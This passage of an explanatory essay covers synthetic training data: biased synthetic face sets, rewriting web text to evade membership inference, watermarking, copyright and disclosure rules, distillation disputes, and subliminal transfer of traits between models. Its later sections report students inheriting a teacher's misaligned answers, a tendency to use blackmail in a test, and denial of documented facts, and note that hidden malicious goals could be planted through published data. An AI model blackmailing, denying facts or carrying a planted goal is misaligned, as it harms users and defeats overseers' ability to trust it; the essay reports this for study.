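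They hoped that the real photographs used to train the generator would leave a fainter trace of the same kind. The real dataset with the lowest score was one of the generator's sources in six of the eleven cases. But seven of the generators had used FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr, so guessing FFHQ every time would have been right slightly more often. The result is therefore weak evidence that an outsider can trace a recogniser back to the photographs.

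The first step could still be useful, because a regulator that knows which public synthetic dataset a company used can look up how it was made. The method would not work if the company generated its own faces and kept them private, because it requires samples from the dataset the company used. It also requires access to the recogniser's embeddings, which a commercial product may not reveal.

### False confidence about diversity

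Developers also use synthetic faces to make up for a lack of variety in real ones. Face recognition has often worked less well for people with darker skin, and generating faces of an underrepresented group is much easier than photographing more people. Whitney and Norman warn that this can lead to "diversity-washing", in which a dataset looks representative but is not.

One of them had run into the problem while making synthetic faces to test recognisers. The software let the user choose characteristics such as age, race and hair. When asked to assign race at random, it returned a set that looked varied and had equal numbers of men and women, but most of the faces were white because it offered too few variations of Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

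The second example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 faces built from scans of 511 people. Only 30 of those people were Black men, and several other groups were even smaller. If a developer used the scans to generate 10,000 faces of Black men, each real man would be the basis for an average of 333. Software can vary the hair, expression and clothing, but it has little information about how other Black men's faces differ.

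Tests on real faces support part of this concern. The 2025 review by Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected results from recognisers tested on photographs of four ethnic groups. These are some of the results for the two groups between which the synthetic datasets usually differed most:

| Training data | Type | African faces | Caucasian faces | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M | Real | 97.63% | 98.98% | 1.35 |
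| VariFace | Synthetic | 93.63% | 95.90% | 2.27 |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 88.35% | 94.20% | 5.85 |
| Vec2Face | Synthetic | 84.15% | 90.28% | 6.13 |
| DigiFace-1M | Synthetic | 65.55% | 72.58% | 7.03 |
| DCFace | Synthetic | 80.73% | 89.50% | 8.77 |

Three of the four synthetic datasets have a wider gap than CASIA-WebFace. The exception is VariFace, whose makers deliberately balanced the people they generated. Its gap is less than half that of CASIA-WebFace, and a recogniser trained on it is more accurate for both groups. Synthetic faces can therefore add real variety, but to confirm this a developer has to test the recogniser on real people from each group, not just count the faces. That test again requires photographs, preferably from people who agreed to provide them.

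### Were the scraped collections worse?

Supporters of synthetic faces can fairly say that critics should compare them with scraped photographs, which most developers would otherwise have used and which expose everyone in them. The original makers no longer distribute ten of the 16 real collections listed in the 2025 review, and major conferences now warn researchers against using withdrawn data, but copies often still circulate online. If researchers download synthetic faces instead, fewer people will have the real photographs. Even a flawed synthetic dataset probably reveals far fewer people than a scraped one.

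The accuracy is also good enough to make the switch realistic for some purposes. With six million synthetic images, VariFace reached 95.7% on the five standard tests, one point above CASIA-WebFace. The largest real collections still do better. On the three tests where the review compares them, the best real collection reaches 99.1% and VariFace 97.2%.

This is a strong case for sharing synthetic faces instead of scraped photographs, but it does not justify the scraping. A developer who wants a new generator still needs real faces, so demand for the old collections may continue. Someone might also object to helping build face recognition at all, even if the system never reveals her face. Whitney and Norman cite research showing that a recogniser becomes more accurate at identifying people whose photographs were in its training data. A synthetic dataset that reproduces someone's identity could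 plausibly have the same effect.

Even specialists can misjudge which datasets are safe. The 2025 review recommended CemiFace and two other datasets for training. Its authors had noticed that CemiFace contained repeated images, but treated this as a labelling problem. Several of them later reported, in the 2026 study, that the repeated images were photographs of real people.

Some sources have better consent, but models trained on them are often less accurate. Photographers released the images in FFHQ under permissive licences, but the people pictured may not have agreed. Microsoft's DigiFace-1M uses scans of 511 people who consented, but its faces look unnatural, and a recogniser trained on half a million of them averages only 83.5% on the five tests. Another team raised the average to 88.1% by making faces like these more realistic, but they used a generator trained on WebFace42M, a collection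 of 42 million scraped photographs.

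## Rewritten web text: detecting and disclosing where training data came from

Developers of language models, like makers of face recognisers, usually start from material they collected without asking. Many now use one model to rewrite web pages and train another on the results. The rewritten text keeps much of the original's information but little of its wording, so authors will find it harder to discover that anyone used their work.

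### Why developers rewrite the web

Developers have already collected most of the web text that is easy to copy, and much of it is repetitive or badly written. Rewriting lets them use pages they would otherwise throw away. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common kinds of rewriting, in which a model turns each page into either clear, Wikipedia-style prose or questions and answers like those a chatbot will handle.

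Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, document FinePhrase, a complete pipeline for rewriting web text. The team, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, took pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They had SmolLM2, a small 1.7-billion-parameter language model, rewrite the pages as maths problems, FAQs, tables or tutorials. This produced 1.35 billion texts containing 486 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and took about six days on 100 processors.

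To test whether rewriting helped, the team trained small models on different mixtures and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on the least educational pages scored 8.8, and one trained on the most educational pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten versions of the poor ones raised the score to 13.0. The team acknowledges that some of the gain may come from rewriting pages into formats that resemble the benchmarks. Models also did better when the training data included some original web text.

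A rewriter with 27 billion parameters was generally no better than one with a billion, so almost any developer can afford to rewrite web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that its similar method contributed to the seven-trillion-token training set of a commercial model. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how a German model's developers used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of weaker German text. The rewritten text was about an eighth shorter, probably because the rewriter dropped repetitive and colloquial passages.

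These developers wanted better data and described how they made it. Niklaus and colleagues also published their prompts and code. But one of their checks shows how rewriting can hide a source. They searched their data for word sequences from the benchmarks and found fewer in the rewritten text than in the original pages. That is reassuring about copied test questions, but a search for matching words would miss a question that the rewriter had paraphrased. An author searching the data for her own sentences would miss paraphrased ones for the same reason.

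### How rewriting defeats detection

*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a developer rewrites text to hide where it came from. The developer can then make the literally true claim that it did not train on the originals.

An owner who suspects a model can try membership inference. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text:

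loss(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on. The owner compares the losses on her own texts with those on similar texts that the developer certainly did not use.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, Meta's 2023 language model, on Wikipedia texts. The loss test separated these training texts from unseen ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the texts "in a lyrical style" with vivid imagery and fine-tuned Llama-2 on the rewritten versions instead. When they tested this model with the original texts, the loss test's AUC fell to 0.539, and the AUCs of four other detection tests fell to between 0.52 and 0.60.

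The experiments used 100 training texts and 100 unseen ones. With groups that small, chance alone would usually produce an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58, so the owner would have no evidence.

### Guessing how the developer rewrote the text

The owner could recover the signal if she had the rewritten texts. Li and colleagues' method, synthesis data reversion, tries to produce something close enough:

1. List 23 types of writing, such as lyrics, news reports, recipes and interviews. Have a second language model rewrite the opening sentences of the owner's texts in each type.
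2. Give these openings to the suspect model and measure how confidently it continues them. Keep the five types that make it most confident.
3. Rewrite all the owner's texts and the comparison texts in each of the five types, then run the detection test. Keep the type that separates the two groups best.
4. See how the suspect model continues a rewritten opening, and ask the second model how to change the rewriting instruction so that its output looks more like that continuation. Keep a change only if it improves the separation, and repeat.

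The team also tried ten rewriting instructions that did not belong to any of the 23 types, including a Facebook post, a business email and a scientific abstract. These are the average results for the loss test:

| Suspect model and source | AUC with original texts | AUC with the method | Training texts caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9% → 23% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11% → 27% |
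| Falcon, Wikipedia | 0.644 | 0.712 | 12% → 20% |
| Pythia, general web pages | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7% → 13% |
| Pythia, Hacker News | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6% → 9% |

In the last column, the test is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of unseen texts. The score of 0.539 came from a single lyrical instruction, and none of the table's scores is a recovery from it. For a very similar lyrical instruction on Pythia, the average AUC over five tests rose from 0.540 to 0.692.

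Judging by the averages, lyrical rewriting also seems to hide a source unusually well. Even without the new method, the loss test scored 0.645 for Llama-2, which would be hard to explain by chance with 100 texts in each group. A publisher with a large archive might therefore be able to show that a developer used the archive as a whole. Proving the use of one particular article would be much harder, since the test misses most individual articles even with the method.

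The method often picks the wrong type of writing. When the developer had turned the texts into stories, it chose frequently asked questions, yet the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74. So a successful test does not show how the developer rewrote the texts. Li and colleagues say that their 23 types are too coarse because linguists drew them up for other purposes. For texts rewritten as academic articles, the AUC rose only from 0.525 to 0.546.

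Because the method keeps the instruction that best separates the two groups, it might produce evidence against an innocent developer. The team checked this with a model that had never seen the texts or any rewritten version of them, and the scores stayed close to 0.5. This is good evidence against that risk, though it comes from one model and two sources. A careful owner would choose the instruction using some of her texts and run the final test on others.

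The conditions also favoured the owner. The developer trained the model on only 100 texts, 30 times each. A model trained once on a blog post among billions of other pages will probably retain much less of it. Li and colleagues describe the suspect model as a black box, but the loss test needs the probability it assigns to each token, which many commercial services do not reveal. An owner who can get these probabilities could run the search in about two to 13 hours, for $7 to $39 in fees, depending on how many times she refines the instruction.

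### Watermarks that survive training

Someone who expects a developer to train on her text can watermark it in advance. A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but someone with a secret key can detect. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on the text picks up the pattern.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested such watermarks at Meta. In the basic scheme they build on, the key gives every possible next word v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The model then chooses the word with the highest value of

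Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the probability it gives that word. Suppose two words are equally likely and the key gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The values are 0.81 and 0.09, so the model picks the first. If the model strongly prefers one word, that word usually wins even with a lower number. With a probability of 90% and a number of 0.5, it scores 0.46, whereas a 10% word with a number of 0.9 scores 0.35. Over many words, the text contains more high-numbered choices than chance would produce, without becoming less natural.

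The team had a teacher model write watermarked solutions to maths problems and trained a smaller student on about 2,000 of them. They then ran the student on the same solutions and checked whether its top prediction for each next word tended to have a high number. Even a simple version of the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁴, so chance was not a plausible explanation. Training on the watermarked solutions still raised the student's score on a school maths test from 64.5% to 79.9%.

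The test can mislead if the tester is careless. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that a model may favour the marked words because they appeared earlier in its input, or because it happens to write like the model that made the text. Sander and colleagues count each repeated phrase only once to avoid the first problem. They also need to see the student's predictions, which is easy if its developer has published the model but may be impossible otherwise.

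An author who wants to protect her own writing needs a watermark she can add before publishing. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) proposes having a watermarked model rewrite the whole text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make smaller edits. They choose 250 pairs of common words at random, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and edit the texts so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To test a suspect model, they have it generate thousands of texts and check whether those pairs also appear together more often than other pairs. They can do this without access to the model's probabilities.

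Their test found the watermark in 58 of 60 fine-tuned models, compared with 36 for TRACE. When marked text made up only 3.3% of the data, they could still detect the watermark in all four kinds of model they tried. At 0.7%, they could detect it only in the two larger ones. The watermark also survived when some words were deleted or replaced with synonyms.

But Huang and colleagues do not claim that the watermark survives complete rewriting, and they cite earlier work showing that no strong watermark can survive every possible rewrite. A pipeline like FinePhrase replaces nearly all of an author's wording, so it would probably remove her watermark without anyone intending to. If the rewriting model adds its own watermark, the company that owns the model may be able to trace the text into later models. That watermark identifies the company and contains no information about the author.

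### What copyright protects after rewriting

Suppose Nadia writes a blog about restoring cast-iron pans. One post explains which oil to use and what temperature to set the oven to, and tells stories about her grandmother's kitchen. A developer copies the post, has a model rewrite it as questions and answers, and trains another model on them.

US copyright protects the way Nadia expresses herself, but not the facts and methods she describes, however long she took to work them out. If the list gives only the oil and the temperature in new words, it probably contains nothing she owns. A closer paraphrase is riskier because copyright also covers adaptations. If it follows her order, examples and jokes, it may infringe even if no sentence matches. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York let news publishers pursue a claim that the AI company Cohere had infringed their copyright with summaries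 that closely paraphrased their articles. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is closer to Nadia's case, because it concerned training data that people had rewritten. Ross, a start-up that wanted to build a legal search tool, bought training questions and answers from a contractor. The contractor's lawyers had written them using headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The contractor had told the lawyers not to simply copy and paste the headnotes. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware compared the questions with the headnotes and the opinions, and still found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, largely because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw.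 Ross appealed.

The judge's approach suggests that courts would have to assess rewritten data text by text. A table of oven temperatures might be acceptable even if a chatty tutorial based on the same post was not. Nobody could do this by hand for a dataset of a billion texts.

A developer who rewrites Nadia's post first copies it, even if the rewrite contains none of her expression. The US Copyright Office treats this copying as needing its own justification. In its pre-publication report on generative AI training, released in May 2025, it says developers reproduce works when they download them, convert them to other formats or make modified versions for a dataset. The Office thinks training will often be transformative, which favours fair use. But it concludes that making commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content goes beyond established fair use, especially if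 the developer obtained the works illegally.

Two California judges took different approaches to this copying in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately. He held that Anthropic's training and its scanning of books it had bought were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria assessed Meta's downloading in light of its eventual purpose, training. He ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm, but said that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

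Neither case involved rewritten text. Under Alsup's approach, a developer who pirated a cookbook could be liable for keeping the pirated copy even if it trained only on a list of facts. Under Chhabria's, liability would depend more on how the finished model affected the market for cookbooks. Rewriting the text might not help the developer there, since a model can compete with authors without repeating their sentences. Nadia's case against the copying is weaker than the cookbook author's because she put her post on the open web.

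In the European Union, a company may copy web pages for text and data mining if it has lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. For online work, the opt-out must be in a form that software can read. As with anonymisation under the GDPR, the rights holder has to object before the company processes the work.

A second company that downloads only the questions and answers never copies Nadia's post, and it owes her nothing under copyright if they contain none of her expression. Reusing the facts isn't laundering, because she never had a right to control them. But she might have wanted credit or readers for her blog, and rewriting removes her name and any link to her site.

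### The EU summary and California's AB 2013

Nadia can object only if she finds out what happened. Two laws require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. This applies to models placed on the EU market from August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems made available to Californians.

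They differ most in what developers must say about synthetic data:

| What the public can learn | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes, if the provider made it or had it made | Yes |
| What kind of data it was | Yes, for example text or images | No specific requirement |
| Which model generated it | Yes, including a provider's own unreleased models | No |
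| Why the developer used it | No specific requirement | Optional |

If Nadia's developer trains only on rewritten text, European rules require it to state that it used synthetic text and to identify the rewriter. The template has a separate section on scraped websites, but the developer might argue that it only showed those pages to the rewriter and did not train on them. That reading would defeat much of the law's purpose, which includes helping copyright holders enforce their rights. Even on a stricter reading, a large provider has to name only the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, so a small blog about pans would probably not be listed.

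The synthetic data section also leaves a gap because it covers only data that the provider made or commissioned. A company that downloads a public synthetic dataset like FinePhrase would instead list it among its public datasets, if the dataset is large enough. Readers can look up how Hugging Face made FinePhrase, but a less open publisher might not explain how it made its data.

AB 2013 defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Nadia's post is seed data in this sense, but the line on synthetic data requires the developer to disclose only whether the system "used or continuously uses" such generation. Other lines may require it to disclose more. The developer must summarise the datasets used "in the development" of the system, including their sources or owners, which arguably covers pages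 it collected for rewriting. It must also disclose any cleaning, processing or other modification of its datasets, and the purpose. But the summary need only be high-level, so a phrase like "publicly available web pages" might be enough.

Neither law requires the developer to list the sources someone else used to train the rewriter. In Europe, a reader who knows the rewriter's name can look for its own public summary. There may not be one, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10²² for a model with one billion parameters and two trillion tokens, well below the threshold. Niklaus and colleagues found that a billion parameters is usually enough for rewriting, so the smallest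 suitable rewriters may not need a summary.

If the rewriter's developer offers the model to the public in California, it must publish its own documentation. The other developer does not have to name the rewriter, so Nadia may not know whose documentation to read.

### Terms on a model's output

A developer who trains on rewritten text may also have obligations, mostly contractual, to the company whose model rewrote it. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright does not protect material generated entirely by AI, and in March an appeals court ruled that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. A company therefore has little basis to claim copyright in what its model writes, but it can require customers to agree to conditions before using the model.

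The conditions on training with a model's output vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using output to train competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 allows training on its output, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Under Google's terms for Gemma 3, a model trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly to Gemma counts as a derivative, so Google's restrictions on harmful uses apply to it too. SmolLM2 and Qwen3-8B have a permissive licence with no such conditions.

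These rules show that a licence can extend requirements for credit and promises about use to synthetic data. Enforcing them is harder once the data passes to someone else. A company that downloads a dataset of Llama's output may never have accepted Meta's licence, and Meta would struggle to hold the company to it without copyright in the text.

Companies now argue publicly over these conditions, usually about distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher's output to copy some of its abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic called it the largest known distillation attack on the company and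 argued that distillation would help China catch up with the company's most advanced models.

Chen and Zhang (2026) presented a Chinese view in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told them that distillation was a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment.

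The argument grew in September, when US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack was a double standard.

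The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that would not excuse using fake accounts or breaking terms of service. Anthropic can count suspicious exchanges on its own servers, but the count does not show what Alibaba trained on or how much its models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had similarly complained in July about a lack of evidence for US claims against Moonshot, another Chinese lab. A radioactive watermark could link a teacher model's output to a particular student model, but only if the teacher's owner had added it beforehand.

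The exchanges may also involve people outside the dispute. In September Anthropic accused several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, of misusing their users' data. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports its allegation that Chinese models had leaked Chinese users' data to Claude for distillation. If so, those users' messages became source data for Claude's answers. Terms that forbid distillation protect Anthropic's business, so the users would have to rely on privacy law or their own provider's promises.

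Nadia is in a weaker position than Anthropic, which could make its customers accept terms, watch how they used Claude and close their accounts. Most of the companies that copied her blog never agreed to anything with her, and she cannot tell from her server logs which of them had it rewritten.

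## What a student model inherits from the model that wrote its training data

Disputes over distillation are mostly about the abilities a student model copies from its teacher. A student can also pick up the teacher's preferences and bad habits, sometimes from text that contains no mention of them. Because the source here is a model, we need to ask whether its behaviour persists in the synthetic data and whether its developer's promises about that behaviour still apply.

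### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described an experiment that they later published in *Nature*, in April 2026:

1. Take a language model, such as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and tell it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls, on the lists that remain. This is the student.
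4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, gave the same answer 12% of the time. This second student was a control, because training on thousands of lists of numbers might by itself have changed the model's answers.

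The team also used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that recommends things its developers and users would not want. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. Students trained on the teacher's written reasoning for maths problems also gave harmful answers, even though the team had kept only correct answers and reasoning that looked harmless. Students trained on the reasoning of ordinary teachers did not change in this way.

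Cloud and colleagues then looked for the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the data, put samples of it in a model's prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods detected the traits reliably.

### Why the starting point matters

In these experiments, the numbers changed only students that started from the same model as the teacher, or a close relative. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not those based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

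So the likely explanation is that adjusting a model's animal preferences slightly changes everything else it does, including which numbers it generates. A student with the same parameters can match those numbers through a similar adjustment, which also shifts its animal preferences. The lists probably don't contain a code for "owl" that any model could learn.

The team proved a theorem along these lines, and a simplified version is short. Let θ be the parameters that both models start from, and d the small change that turned the original model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output for some input responds to small changes in θ. The teacher's output then differs from the original's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

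s = η · JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is

d · s = η · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer whenever the two models' outputs differ, whatever the input is about. This holds only if the student starts from θ. Otherwise, its matrix differs from the teacher's, and the overlap can be negative.

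This guarantees only the direction of one small step, not the result of thousands. It also applies to a teacher whose parameters have changed, but the owl teacher had the original parameters and an extra instruction.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the signal depends on meaningful associations. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared, which should have weakened any such association, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from arbitrary quirks of a particular model, which would explain why readers cannot find it.

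### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Many more developers train on rewritten text than on lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to dolphins. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

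This student chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gain was 11 points for eagles but only two or three for elephants and wolves, and there was no clear effect for owls.

When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, its student still gained 18 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone do not explain the gain.

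A developer who uses a model to rewrite web pages might check that each new version keeps the original's meaning. This experiment suggests that this check would miss what the rewriting model's preferences add. The risk is probably smaller in practice, because Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, whereas developers often train a different model from scratch on the rewritten pages.

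### Disagreements over how far the effect reaches

Outsiders can no longer repeat the main GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service they relied on. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) used models that anyone can download. It confirmed the effect in Qwen but found a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral.

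The results also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump, a Qwen student mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students mentioned elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In their tests, as the rank increased, the effect grew and then shrank, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time without a system prompt,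 compared with 9% for the original model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts the stronger part of this claim. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and a preference still passed from teacher to student. The two results are compatible if full fine-tuning makes the effect harder to produce in some models without ruling it out. OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service worked, so nobody can tell whether LoRA explains the original results.

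Tang and colleagues also found that teacher and student need not start from the same model. They trained thousands of students on numbers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
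| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore unnecessary, but it makes a large effect much more likely. This pattern may not hold when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the words the teacher chose. In that setting, teacher-student pairs that shared a starting model did not consistently show a larger effect. A company can use those probabilities when it distils its own models, but a rival that collects answers through a chatbot usually cannot.

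The studies also conflict on what carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students showed 5% to 36%. In GPT-4.1 nano, by contrast, shuffling the teacher's numbers among its answers had sharply reduced the effect, even though every number remained. Researchers will struggle to design a filter that removes the signal if they don't know what it is.

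### Filtering in more realistic training

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from Google DeepMind, examines habits that real models already had. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on a larger Gemini model's answers to 10,000 varied prompts. The student acquired the teacher's tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to use blackmail in a contrived test. These habits largely disappeared when the student was trained on other models' answers to the same prompts.

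The team then dropped the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. This hardly reduced the confusion about the year. The confusion disappeared when the team kept those prompts but used another model's answers.

Google DeepMind takes this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models did not share initial parameters. The Pythia results weaken that argument, though their cross-model effects were mostly small. If subliminal learning was not the cause, mild versions of the habits may have survived in the remaining answers. Under either explanation, developers can't rely on deleting suspicious examples to keep such habits out of a student model.

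Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reports a similar result with models from different companies. The teacher, a Qwen model, denied documented facts on politically sensitive Chinese topics about 44% of the time. It answered 20,000 general prompts, and a classifier flagged only four of the results as sensitive. After training on the rest, a Llama student denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1%. Adding 660 questions about China, answered by an honest model, lowered this to about 5%. Conmy notes that more general political content may be responsible.

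This kind of inheritance isn't inevitable. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained students on a heavily censored DeepSeek model's answers to finance questions. The students were no more censored than the model they started from. The study comes from a company that has an interest in this result because it promotes its own finance models, but answers on a narrow subject may well transmit less than answers to 20,000 varied prompts do.

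### What a record of the generator should contain

Whether a dataset transmits a trait depends partly on which model is trained on it. The same list of numbers can change GPT-4.1 nano and leave Qwen unchanged, so a publisher cannot certify that a file is free of unwanted traits just by reading it. Simple statistical tests do little better. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, its AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

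More specialised methods may help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a trait from how training changed the student's parameters, without using the data. But this works only after training and requires access to the model. The paper also cites earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from the training data, so a trait can sometimes be detected there.

With a record of where the data came from, a developer would at least know which teacher to test. The *Nature* paper, as quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, says safety evaluations may need to cover "the origins of models and training data". Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking provenance and evaluating the generator directly.

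The owl-loving teacher and the neutral one were the same model with different instructions, so a disclosure that gave only the model's name, as the EU's template requires, would not distinguish them. A useful record would also include the system prompt, the prompts the model answered, any filtering, and any further training the model had received. Further training matters because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

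The record may have to cover more than one generation of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student model taught the next. Traits that reached the first student faded slowly or held steady in later ones.

A developer can use a complete record to decide what to examine, but could still miss the problem by examining too narrowly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that liked emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A record is also useless if the publisher lies, and a malicious publisher probably would. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal and publish useful training data from it.

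### A preference is not a promise

Suppose a company runs a maths tutor for children, built on a language model. The company has trained the model to be patient and to refuse requests for violent material. It also runs a separate filter for messages about self-harm, employs staff to respond to them, and has promised parents that the tutor will never advertise anything. A second company collects 50,000 worked solutions from the tutor and trains its own model on them.

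The new model will probably explain fractions much as the tutor does. If both companies started from the same base model, it might also acquire an unrelated quirk, such as a tendency to favor one brand of calculator. It cannot acquire the filter or the staff, because neither was part of the tutor's model.

The second company isn't bound by the promise about advertising either. Its model might avoid advertising because of something it learned from the tutor, but parents could not rely on that, because the company could change the model next week without breaking its word to anyone. Children who use the new model have the same reason to want protection, so training on the tutor's output gets around the promise without fulfilling it.

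The first company could write the promise into its terms of use, as Google does with its restrictions on Gemma 3, but the second company would then be bound because it agreed to those terms, regardless of what its model had learned. Parents therefore cannot use evidence that student models inherit traits to determine who has promised them what.

### Does safety training survive?

The tutor's refusals are a harder case, because they are part of its behaviour and might in principle pass to a student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but some independent experiments support the claim.

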